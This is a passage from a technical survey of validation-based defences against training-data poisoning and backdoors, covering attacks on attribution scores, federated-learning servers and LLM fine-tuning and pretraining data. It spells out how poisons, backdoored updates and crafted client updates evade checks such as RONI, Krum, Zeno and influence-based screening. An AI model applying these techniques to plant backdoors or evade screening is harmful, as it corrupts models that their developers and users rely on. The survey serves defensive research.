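StingRay also needs good information about some systems. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the malware detector's features, at most 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 50% when the attacker knew them all. An attacker with a tenth of the training data succeeded 27% of the time. Limiting the attacker's knowledge protected the photo classifier much less. Attacks still succeeded 63% to 71% of the time when the attacker couldn't see the outer part of each image. Suciu and colleagues skipped the check on each poison's impact in these experiments, so an attacker with partial knowledge who also has to pass RONI might do worse.

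### Raising a point's score

An attacker who wants to offset harm has to make a point look useful. Research on paying for training data suggests that this is possible, at least for estimated scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that ranks its training points by their estimated contribution to the prediction on each validation example and pays for the top 100. A dishonest contributor makes small changes to real data, but not to its labels, to get more points into the top 100.

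Researchers have tested two methods. In the Shadow Attack, the contributor knows the training algorithm and can collect data similar to the company's. The contributor trains imitation models, calculates how much each point would contribute to them, and adjusts the points to increase their contribution. In the Outlier Attack, the contributor can only submit inputs to the company's existing model and observe its predictions. The contributor alters each image until the model is less confident of the correct label. Such images produce larger gradients in training, and many scoring methods give more weight to points with large gradients.

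The contributor supplied 100 of 11,000 training images in the experiments below. Two of them used TRAK, a method related to influence functions.

| Model | Scoring method | Share of payments with unaltered images | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on digits | Influence functions | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Small network on digits | TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
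| Larger network on CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |

Random changes of the same size had little effect on the digits and raised the CIFAR-10 share only to 1.25%. In a smaller experiment with Data Shapley values, the Shadow Attack raised the share from 1.5% to 4.4%. (Wang and colleagues give each new share as a percentage of the old one, so an "inflation" of 185% in their paper means an increase of 85%.)

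The attacks work even though the contributor never sees the company's next model. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, altering one of $n$ training points changes the influence scores by an amount proportional to $1/n$. If most of the training data stays the same from one round to the next, a point that scores highly on the old model will probably score highly on the new one.

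Their contributor wants to make money, not to damage the model, so the experiments don't show that a harmful point can earn a high score. But a poisoner only needs a score above the rejection threshold, not a place in the top 100. A defender who uses influence functions to avoid retraining should therefore assume that an attacker can manipulate the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about memorization scores, which measure how much a model's prediction on an example depends on having trained on it. Its attack needs only the model's outputs.

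Retraining without all of one contributor's data should be harder to fool, because large gradients alone wouldn't improve the result. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. The defender would also need to check more than overall performance. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes attackers who steer their contribution scores without lowering the shared model's accuracy, and points out that most defences are designed to detect participants who make the model worse.

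One set of points can also hide the effect of another. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) combines backdoor examples with "camouflage" examples that suppress the backdoor. The backdoor becomes active when the model's owner removes the influence of the camouflage examples through machine unlearning, which companies may use when people ask them to delete their data. With backdoor examples fixed at 1% of the data, adding more camouflage made the backdoor weaker before unlearning and stronger after it. RONI tests additions to the training data, so it wouldn't test this step. A defender would have to run the same tests on each deletion request before accepting it.

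### Clean data that activates a poison

In the examples so far, the attacker supplied every point the attack needed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisons that do little until someone adds clean data. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

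Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced at most 4% German. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could account for the German influence. The clean data seem to work by including the task without that influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

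Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. Let $u$ be the part of the trait that the model connects with the task, and $v$ the part that it connects with the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training in effect minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2.$$

The first term is small when the task and trigger together account for the whole trait. The clean examples push $u$ towards zero, and do so more strongly the more they resemble the poisoned ones, which $q$ measures on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for the model's resistance to change. Here $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a far more prominent feature than one name. The solution for the trigger is

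$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples, $a = 50$ and $c = 1,500$, $v$ is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the similarity to the measured 0% and 72% isn't strong evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

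The effect also appeared in other settings:

- Training on 600 outdated bird names, all given to Michael, made Qwen3-8B sound like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 72%.
- Some examples showed a model cheating on tests after an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. In a training set of the same size in which 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.
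- A small image classifier trained on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. It then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

In the last case, the poison was harmful on its own. The classifier nearly always labeled a patched 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7, with or without the clean pictures. A defender who tested those digits with the patch would have found the backdoor but underestimated how far it could spread.

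The attacker must know or guess what clean data the defender will add. In the German attack, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. That attack also requires poisoned examples from the same base model that the defender trains, though the bird-name attack doesn't. Clean data doesn't always strengthen a poison. The 250 documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* worked about equally well with very different amounts of clean text. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, mostly with a method that trains a small number of added parameters, and don't know whether the effect occurs in larger models or in training from scratch.

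RONI would struggle with this attack because it adds one point at a time, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The validation set would also have to mention Michael for RONI to detect the attack. Even then, if the 5,000 poisoned examples are already in the base set, the German answers appear only when the clean lists are added, so a defender testing batches would reject the clean lists and keep the poisoned examples.

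A better test is to train on the full mixture and then remove one source at a time. Removing either the poisoned source or the clean one would eliminate the German answers, so someone would have to look at both to decide which to keep. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing it with others. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they deleted the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the German answers disappeared in all nine.

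## Validation tests on model updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the defender never sees the training data. Many devices or organisations, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. Several hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way without showing each other any patient records. A central server holds the shared model, called the global model, and training runs in rounds:

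1. The server sends the current global model to all the clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client trains its copy briefly on its own data and sends back the change in the model's parameters, called an update.
3. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and applies the result to the global model.

If $G$ stands for the global model's parameters and $U_i$ for the update from client $i$, averaging over $n$ clients gives the new model

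$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i.$$

Federated learning suits a test like RONI because the clients have already done the training. The server can measure the global model's validation performance before and after adding each client's update separately. For 100 clients, that takes 101 evaluations per round and no retraining.

However, the attacker also has more freedom, because a malicious client can send any numbers it likes, including updates that no training data would produce. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, compared poisoned data with crafted updates on a digit classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Poisoned images amounting to 4% of the training data, spread over the malicious clients, raised the error rate under plain averaging from 10% to 15%. When the same clients sent crafted updates,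 the error rate rose to 54%, even though the attacker knew less about the honest clients' data.

### Rejecting the clients that do the most harm

Averaging is easy to attack, so researchers have proposed more robust ways to combine updates. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest client values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the client model closest to its nearest neighbours and makes it the new global model.

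Fang and colleagues designed attacks on both trimmed mean and Krum. The attacker first estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then pushes it the other way. Under trimmed mean, if honest training would raise a parameter, the 20 malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one. The server trims those 20, but it also trims the 20 highest honest values, so the average comes out too low. Under Krum, one malicious client moves every parameter in the wrong direction, and the other 19 send models so close to its model that Krum selects one of the 20. In one test, the attack on Krum raised a neural network's error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%.

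As a defence, Fang and colleagues adapted RONI. The server needs a small validation set and an upper limit $c$ on the number of malicious clients. In each round it does the following:

1. For each client, combine the updates once with that client included and once without it.
2. Measure the error rate of both resulting models on the validation set. The client's impact is the first error rate minus the second.
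3. Remove the $c$ clients with the largest impact and combine the remaining updates.

A second version measures the loss instead of the error rate, and a third removes every client that either of the first two would remove. None of the three has a rejection threshold, so a server that prepares for 20 malicious clients discards at least 20 updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

The table shows the final error rates of a logistic regression model on handwritten digits, with 100 validation images and 20 malicious clients out of 100. When there was no attack, the error rate was between 12% and 14%, with or without the defences.

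| Server combines updates by | Attack designed for | No rejection | Error-rate version | Loss version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Median | Krum | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The loss version completely undid the trimmed-mean attack on a trimmed-mean server. The error-rate version barely helped, probably because the error rate on 100 images can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client in 100 rarely changes it that much.

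All three versions did badly against the Krum attack. If the server leaves out the malicious model that Krum selected, Krum can select one of the 19 near copies instead, so every malicious client appears to have almost no impact. The three poisons around the rival's bid caused the same problem, because removing any one of them changed nothing. Testing groups of similar updates together might work better, but Fang and colleagues didn't try it.

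In several cases, rejection raised the error rate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest clients. They also considered returning to an earlier global model whenever the training error jumps, but the attack causes no jump. The error still falls from round to round but settles at a higher level.

These attacks targeted Krum and trimmed mean, not the rejection step, so an attacker who knew about the validation test might have done more damage.

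### Why honest updates can look harmful

Clients usually have different kinds of data, and an update that suits one client's data may not suit the validation set. Suppose two hospitals train a model that predicts the same length of stay for every patient. All the patients at the first hospital go home the day they arrive, and all those at the second stay for ten days. The validation set contains equal numbers of patients from each hospital, and the loss is half the squared error.

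| Model | Predicted stay (days) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Current global model | 4 | 13.0 |
| After the first hospital's update | 2 | 17.0 |
| After the second hospital's update | 7 | 14.5 |
| After the average of both updates | 4.5 | 12.6 |

Each update alone harms the model, but their average improves it. A server that tests updates separately would reject both, and the model would stop learning. Fang and colleagues' rule avoids this mistake because removing either hospital's update from the average raises the loss. But testing each client as part of the whole group also let the copies hide each other's harm.

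Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tested RONI on individual updates in an extreme case. Each of ten honest clients had images of only one digit, and five malicious clients had images of 1s labelled as 7s. For 3,000 rounds, the server scored every update on 10,000 validation images spread evenly over the digits. Fourteen of the 15 clients had a negative score in every round. The exception was the honest client with the 1s, presumably because its updates repaired the damage from the attack.

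Moving the threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the malicious clients' total scores were similar to those of most honest clients. However, the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival defence, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates over time are unusually similar to one another's. Each client also held examples of only one digit, which is about as uneven as data can get, so RONI might do better where clients' data overlap more.

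Fung and colleagues also show that a targeted attack can have little effect on a model's accuracy on other inputs. With two malicious clients, the model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

### Zeno's score

Fang and colleagues assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, wanted a method that could work with only one honest client. Their server scores each update separately, averages those with the highest scores and ignores the rest. In Zeno, clients send gradients, which the server multiplies by a step size $\gamma$ and subtracts from the model's parameters $x$. The score of an update $u$ is

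$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2,$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on a few validation examples. The first two terms give the estimated fall in loss from applying the update. The last is a penalty on the update's size, with $\rho$ controlling its weight. The server draws new validation examples in each round, after the updates arrive, so clients can't tailor their updates to them.

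An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the model has two parameters, currently 2 and 0. The validation loss is half the square of the first parameter, or 2.0. The second parameter is the weight of a pixel that happens to be blank in every validation image, so changing it has no effect on the measured loss. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and $\rho$ at 0.0005, the values Xie and colleagues used in most of their tests, four clients get these scores:

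| Client | Update | New loss | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 0) | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.378 |
| Reversed gradient | (−2, 0) | 2.42 | −0.42 | 0.002 | −0.422 |
| Large hidden change | (2, 60) | 1.62 | 0.38 | 1.802 | −1.422 |
| Small hidden change | (2, 6) | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.020 | 0.360 |

If the server keeps the two best-scoring updates, it rejects the reversed gradient and the large hidden change. The small hidden change scores almost as well as the honest update, so the server keeps it and half of it ends up in the global model.

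Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 or 12 of them faulty. The faulty clients either trained on wrong labels or sent reversed gradients. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method tested that kept training from breaking down. It used four validation examples per round, so scoring all 20 updates took less computation than one client's training step. But none of the faulty clients tried to get a high score from Zeno.

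The server also has to draw validation examples from the same distribution as all the clients' data combined. That is realistic if the server owns the data and only hands out the work, as in some volunteer computing projects. It is much harder if the clients are hospitals that won't share their records. Even with suitable validation data, Zeno's guarantee is weaker when clients have different data, because the error bound then contains a term that grows with the share of clients the server ignores and doesn't shrink with more training.

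### Updates that contain a backdoor

The small hidden change in the example works like a backdoor. If an attacker alters an honest update so that the model behaves differently only on inputs with a trigger, the validation loss stays the same, and Zeno can penalise only the update's extra size. As with poisoned data, more clean validation examples don't help if none contains the trigger.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes how a malicious client can make a backdoored update that evades detection. The client trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so the model does well on both. It also adds a penalty to its training loss for anything the server's anomaly detector would flag. This penalty may be unnecessary against a validation test, because the ordinary examples already maintain performance on the main task.

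Averaging dilutes a single client's update, so the attacker may also enlarge it. If the server averages updates from ten clients, multiplying the malicious one by ten can put the whole backdoor into the global model in one round. Testing that update separately would probably expose it, because the enlarged change is likely to spoil the model's ordinary predictions, and Zeno's penalty would be 100 times as large. The attack might go undetected if the server tests only the averaged model.

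Some servers can test only the averaged model. An update can reveal private information about a client's data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update.

### Letting clients judge the new model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that works with secure aggregation. After each round, the server sends a random group of clients the new global model and about 20 recently accepted models. Each client tests the models on its own data and votes on whether to accept the new one. If enough clients vote against it, the server returns to the previous model.

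For each class, a client measures how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it, which gives 20 error rates for ten classes. The client calculates how much each rate changed between successive accepted models, and votes against the new model if its changes are unusual compared with those earlier ones. A backdoor that makes the model classify some cars as birds might barely change overall accuracy but noticeably change the error rates for cars or birds.

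Malicious clients can vote too, so rejecting a model must require enough votes that they can't block good models, but few enough that they can't get bad ones accepted. Some honest clients also make mistakes because they have too little relevant data. Andreina and colleagues calculate that if half the honest voters misjudge a model, a group of ten can tolerate at most three malicious voters.

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, a single client tried to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voters had such images. With ten clients voting and five votes needed to reject a model, they caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. When the server judged alone on its own data, it also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. Each result comes from only 15 attacks, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could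 be as high as about 18%.

Another test used an attacker who knew about the defence and adjusted each update until it looked normal on the attacker's own data. Voting by the clients and the server together still caught all of these attacks. Clients voting alone missed 11% in one of three test settings, and the server alone missed 33% in two of the three. Honest clients' data are private and varied, so an update that looks normal on the attacker's data may not look normal on theirs.

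These results may not hold for every backdoor. Striped backgrounds occur in ordinary photos, so learning to misclassify images that contain them is likely to affect other predictions. An artificial trigger could have fewer side effects. The attacker also inserted the whole backdoor in one round. Spreading it over many rounds would make each change smaller, and every poisoned model the clients accepted would become part of the history they use to judge the next one.

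### Newer tests against attackers who know the defence

Weak attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Validation tests remain popular, and *GuardFed* (2025) describes them as more resilient than older statistical methods, though they usually need a clean dataset on the server. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client. The test did much better than trimmed mean and Krum against flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise, but an attacker who knew about it would have little reason to use any of these attacks.

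*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) scores each update by how much it improves accuracy on other clients' private data. Clients split their updates and validation examples into encrypted-looking shares and send them to several computers, which jointly calculate the scores without any of them seeing the originals. When ten of 100 clients are malicious, the system tests each update on data from 21 clients. It drops that update's five highest and five lowest scores, averages the rest, and keeps the 90 updates with the best averages. It also rejects unusually large updates.

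Choi and colleagues designed a separate attack for each defence they tested. To attack their own defence, they let malicious clients give every malicious update the highest possible score and every honest update the lowest. This is at least as damaging as anything those clients could do by tampering with their validation data. On average, only about two of the 21 judges are malicious, so dropping the extreme scores usually removes their influence.

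The table shows the final model's accuracy with ten malicious clients. The other defences limit the size of an update or compare it with a reference update.

| Dataset | SLVR, attacks not designed for it | SLVR, attack designed for it | Other defences, attacks designed for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97–98% | 97% | 45–97% |
| Clothing images | 87% | 83% | 58–80% |
| House numbers | 87–93% | 84% | 19–43% |
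| CIFAR-10 | 77–78% | 73% | 12–29% |

This is good evidence that validation can limit indiscriminate attacks even when the attacker knows the rule. Ordinary updates must improve accuracy to score well, so an attacker who wants to lower accuracy has to give up most of the damage to have an update accepted. Choi and colleagues didn't compare their system with Zeno or the rules of Fang and colleagues, and they assumed the server knows how many clients are malicious.

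They also tested only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoored update can improve accuracy as much as an honest one, and malicious judges could make it score even better by adding examples with the trigger to their validation data. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) found an attack that broke each of the backdoor defences it evaluated. In one of its methods, malicious clients add the defence's scoring function to the loss they minimise. An attacker with data similar to the validation set could do the same with a validation score.

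## Validation-based screening of language-model training data

A company that trains a large language model can usually inspect all its training data, unlike the server in federated learning, but it has far too much data to test one document at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) divided one standard collection of English web text into about 217 million pieces. Even if training a model took one minute, retraining once for each piece would take 413 years, and the effect of any one piece would still be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

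Fine-tuning, a shorter stage that usually follows, trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Fine-tuning datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, so retraining the model for each one is also impractical. Developers can instead estimate the examples' effects from gradients, try out whole datasets on small models, or test the large model after training it.

### Ranking examples by their estimated benefit

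Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, describe a way to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. The developer supplies a few validation examples of the skill and ranks a large dataset by how much each training example should help:

1. Fine-tune a model on a random 5% of the dataset for four passes, saving a copy after each pass.
2. For every example in the dataset, calculate how training on it would change each saved model's parameters, and compress the result to 8,192 numbers.
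3. Calculate and compress the gradients of the validation examples in the same way, and average them within each subtask, such as each language in a multilingual test.
4. Score each training example by how well its gradient lines up with the validation gradients, keep the top 5%, and train the final model on those.

The score comes from a simple approximation. If the model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$, the loss on a validation example $v$ changes by about

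$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L(v), \nabla L(z) \rangle,$$

so it falls when the two gradients point in similar directions. LESS adds up the similarity over the saved models and takes the best result for any subtask:

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(\bar g_{ij},\, u_i(z)\big).$$

Here $\bar g_{ij}$ is the average validation gradient for subtask $j$ on saved model $i$, and $u_i(z)$ is the training example's gradient, adjusted for the update rule usually used to train language models. Using the cosine removes the effect of gradient size, which would otherwise favour examples with short answers. Hammoudeh and Lowd used a similar formula to trace a suspicious prediction, replacing the validation examples with the suspicious input.

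Xia and colleagues tested the method on about 270,000 training examples, with three models and three sets of test questions. Training on the selected 5% beat training on a random 5% in all nine combinations, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full dataset in five. Calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), but the developer can reuse them for any new skill, and each selection then takes less than a minute.

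LESS is stricter than RONI in that it admits only examples that should help, rather than any that do little measurable harm. A poison with no effect on the validation examples would pass RONI but probably wouldn't reach LESS's top 5%.

A poisoned example that also teaches something useful could still be selected. Suppose a clean example has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the validation gradient, and the cutoff for the top 5% is 0.15. An attacker alters the example so that its gradient gains a hidden component, half as large as the original gradient and perpendicular to both the original and validation gradients. The similarity falls to $0.20/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.18, which is still above the cutoff. If 250 such poisons all reached the selected 5%, their share of the training data would rise from 0.09% to 1.9%. This is an inference from the formula, because Xia and colleagues tested the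 selected data for performance gains but not for safety.

Engstrom and colleagues apply a similar idea to pretraining. They estimate a fixed effect $\theta_i$ for each piece of text on the loss for chosen tasks, and predict the loss from training on a set $S$ as

$$\hat L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i.$$

The best set of a given size then contains the pieces with the lowest $\theta_i$. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, training on the selected text worked as well as training on random text with twice as much computation. Some of the selected text looked like nonsense, including a list of phrases such as "There can be adventurer soils." Someone checking the selected text by eye might therefore struggle to distinguish poison from odd but useful text.

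Both methods add up the effects of individual examples, so like the estimates discussed earlier, they can miss poisons that do harm only in combination. They can also overvalue repeated examples. Xia and colleagues point out that two copies of an example get the same high score, although the second probably helps less.

### What 250 documents do to the average loss

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a pretraining attack that gave language models of all four tested sizes a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch. Each poisoned document began with text from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Models with the backdoor produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it.

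The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 0.00016% for the largest (13 billion parameters).

As with other backdoors, the loss on validation text without the trigger may not change. If the developer instead validates on a held-out random sample of the same web data, the sample will contain the same share of poison. For the largest model, about 1.6 in every million validation tokens would come from poisoned documents. A backdoored model assigns a higher probability to gibberish after the trigger, so it predicts these tokens better than a clean model does. If its loss on each of them is lower by 5, the average validation loss falls by about 0.000008. This change is almost certainly too small to measure, and because it is a decrease, it makes the poison look slightly useful.

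A test with the trigger would find the backdoor easily. Adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of the model's output by more than 200, and the researchers considered an increase of 50 enough for a successful attack. But the developer would need to know the trigger fairly precisely. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and similar-looking phrases rarely had that effect.

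More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. They also tested fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger ones.

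### Trying the data on a small model

Small models are good at predicting which data will be useful to larger ones. Xia and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters to select training data for one with 13 billion, and the larger model did better on all three sets of test questions than when it was trained on random data. Even a model with 14 million parameters, which couldn't do the tasks itself, selected useful data for much larger models of the same type.

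Developers can also use small models to test a whole dataset directly. Engstrom and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on each of several selections of web text. Two common methods that choose text resembling the target task often did no better than random selection. The test needed one training run per selection, so it could measure the combined effect of millions of documents.

However, a small model may not learn a backdoor that a large one would, because developers usually train small models on less data, and a smaller random sample contains fewer poisoned documents. Suppose a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, including 250 poisoned documents, and first trains a 600-million-parameter model on a random 12 billion of those tokens. The sample would contain only about 12 poisoned documents. Since 100 weren't enough in the experiments,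 the small model would probably behave normally even if the developer tested it with the right trigger.

The developer could avoid this by including every document from a suspicious source and sampling only the rest of the data. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a small model trained on this mixture should learn the same backdoor. Someone would still have to find the trigger, and doing this for thousands of sources would be difficult.

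### Searching for poison with influence scores

Standard influence scores also often fail to find the training examples responsible for a language model's behavior. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues found standard influence functions ineffective at identifying the training records behind toxic output, so they developed a version that scores individual tokens. *Concept Influence* reports that standard scores tend to pick out generic topics in the question, such as tax relief, instead of the harmful trait the researchers were looking for.

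*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) compares each training example's influence on test inputs before and after their meaning is reversed, for instance by adding "Not:" at the start. The main attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples and changed those examples' sentiment labels to positive. Reversing the meaning should change the sign of a clean example's influence, but a poisoned example's influence should stay strong and keep its sign because it depends on the name.

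With one way of reversing the meaning, only 23 of the 653 examples the method flagged were poisoned. Li had also chosen test inputs that contained the trigger especially often, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

Combining six ways of altering the inputs worked much better in a test on 1,000 examples, about 33 of them poisoned. One rule flagged the examples whose influence varied most between versions and found all the poison, but about a third of the examples it flagged were clean. Another rule flagged only examples that looked suspicious under several alterations and found 91% of the poison with no false positives. The calculation took up to four hours on one GPU, even though the model was small.

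Li couldn't run the full method on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama because it needed too much memory. A simpler influence test found all the poison, but only 5.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since 5% of the whole dataset was poisoned, the test must have flagged about 85% of the data, which makes it almost useless as a filter. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the method.

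In Li's direct check of overall accuracy, the small model scored 56.52% whether it trained on clean or poisoned data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model scored 56.53% before fine-tuning, and training on either dataset hardly changed its accuracy.

An influence score can also serve as a first filter. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses one this way for models that summarise documents, where a poisoned example might pair a positive document with a negative summary. The 20% of examples with the highest scores included 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples. Checking only the top 10% found 71% to 73% of them, and checking the top 50% tripled the false positives. If 500 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the top 20% would contain about 440 poisoned examples and 1,560 clean ones, so the defender would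 need a second test to separate them.

### Judging an example by the shape of its gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, got better results without measuring an example's effect on validation data. They look at how training on the example would change the model's output layer, which converts the model's internal calculations into a choice of token. The gradient for this layer is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ show how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and the example's score is

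$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all $k$ directions ($k$ is 16 by default). With two directions, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.47. Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, so its gradient should be more spread out. They discard examples that score above a threshold set in the gap between the low and high scores.

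The researchers tested four kinds of backdoor on four question-answering datasets, with poison making up 10% of the data. The method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoors stopped working. On one dataset, more than two-fifths of the discarded examples were clean, while on two others fewer than 1% were. On data with no poison, the method kept 97% of the examples on average.

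Zhao and colleagues also attacked their own defence by adding ordinary sentences to the poisoned questions and putting part of the correct answer before the malicious text, to make the gradients look more normal. The method still found all the poison. But in every attack, including this one, the poisoned answers ended with the same text telling the user to click a malicious link. An attacker who wanted a less uniform change in behaviour might be harder to catch.

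Scoring an example took 20 to 50 milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one GPU would need 50 to 126 days to score the 217 million pieces of web text, and probably more because the pieces are longer than most questions. A large developer could afford that, but Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and don't know whether the method works in pretraining.

### Scoring data against unsafe answers

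Some data can weaken a model's safety without containing a trigger or anything obviously harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data that passed a safety screen could still make a small research model misaligned. The screen checked the data's content, not its effect on a trained model.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of training data by reversing the usual validation test. Their validation set contains examples of bad behaviour, and they remove training examples whose gradients would make that behaviour more likely. A defender can therefore look for a particular harm even if training on the data leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

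They first tested the score on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code. In one model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In another, the figure was only 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%, so any threshold that caught most of the insecure code would also reject a lot of secure code. The test relied on models already trained on the insecure code and on harmful answers those models had produced, and a developer screening new data would have neither.

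Reddy and colleagues' larger experiment is more realistic in this respect. They used a model with 600 million parameters to score the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, against about 43,000 unsafe responses from another source. To save time, they calculated gradients for only the model's last four main blocks of layers. The scoring took about eight GPU-hours (an hour on eight GPUs), whereas Li's method would need about 3,800 GPU-hours for as many examples.

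They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned three other models on the rest. They then attacked each model with harmful requests followed by a string of text optimised to make it comply. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language model judging content | 20% removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
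| Llama | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo | 48% | 46% | 41% |

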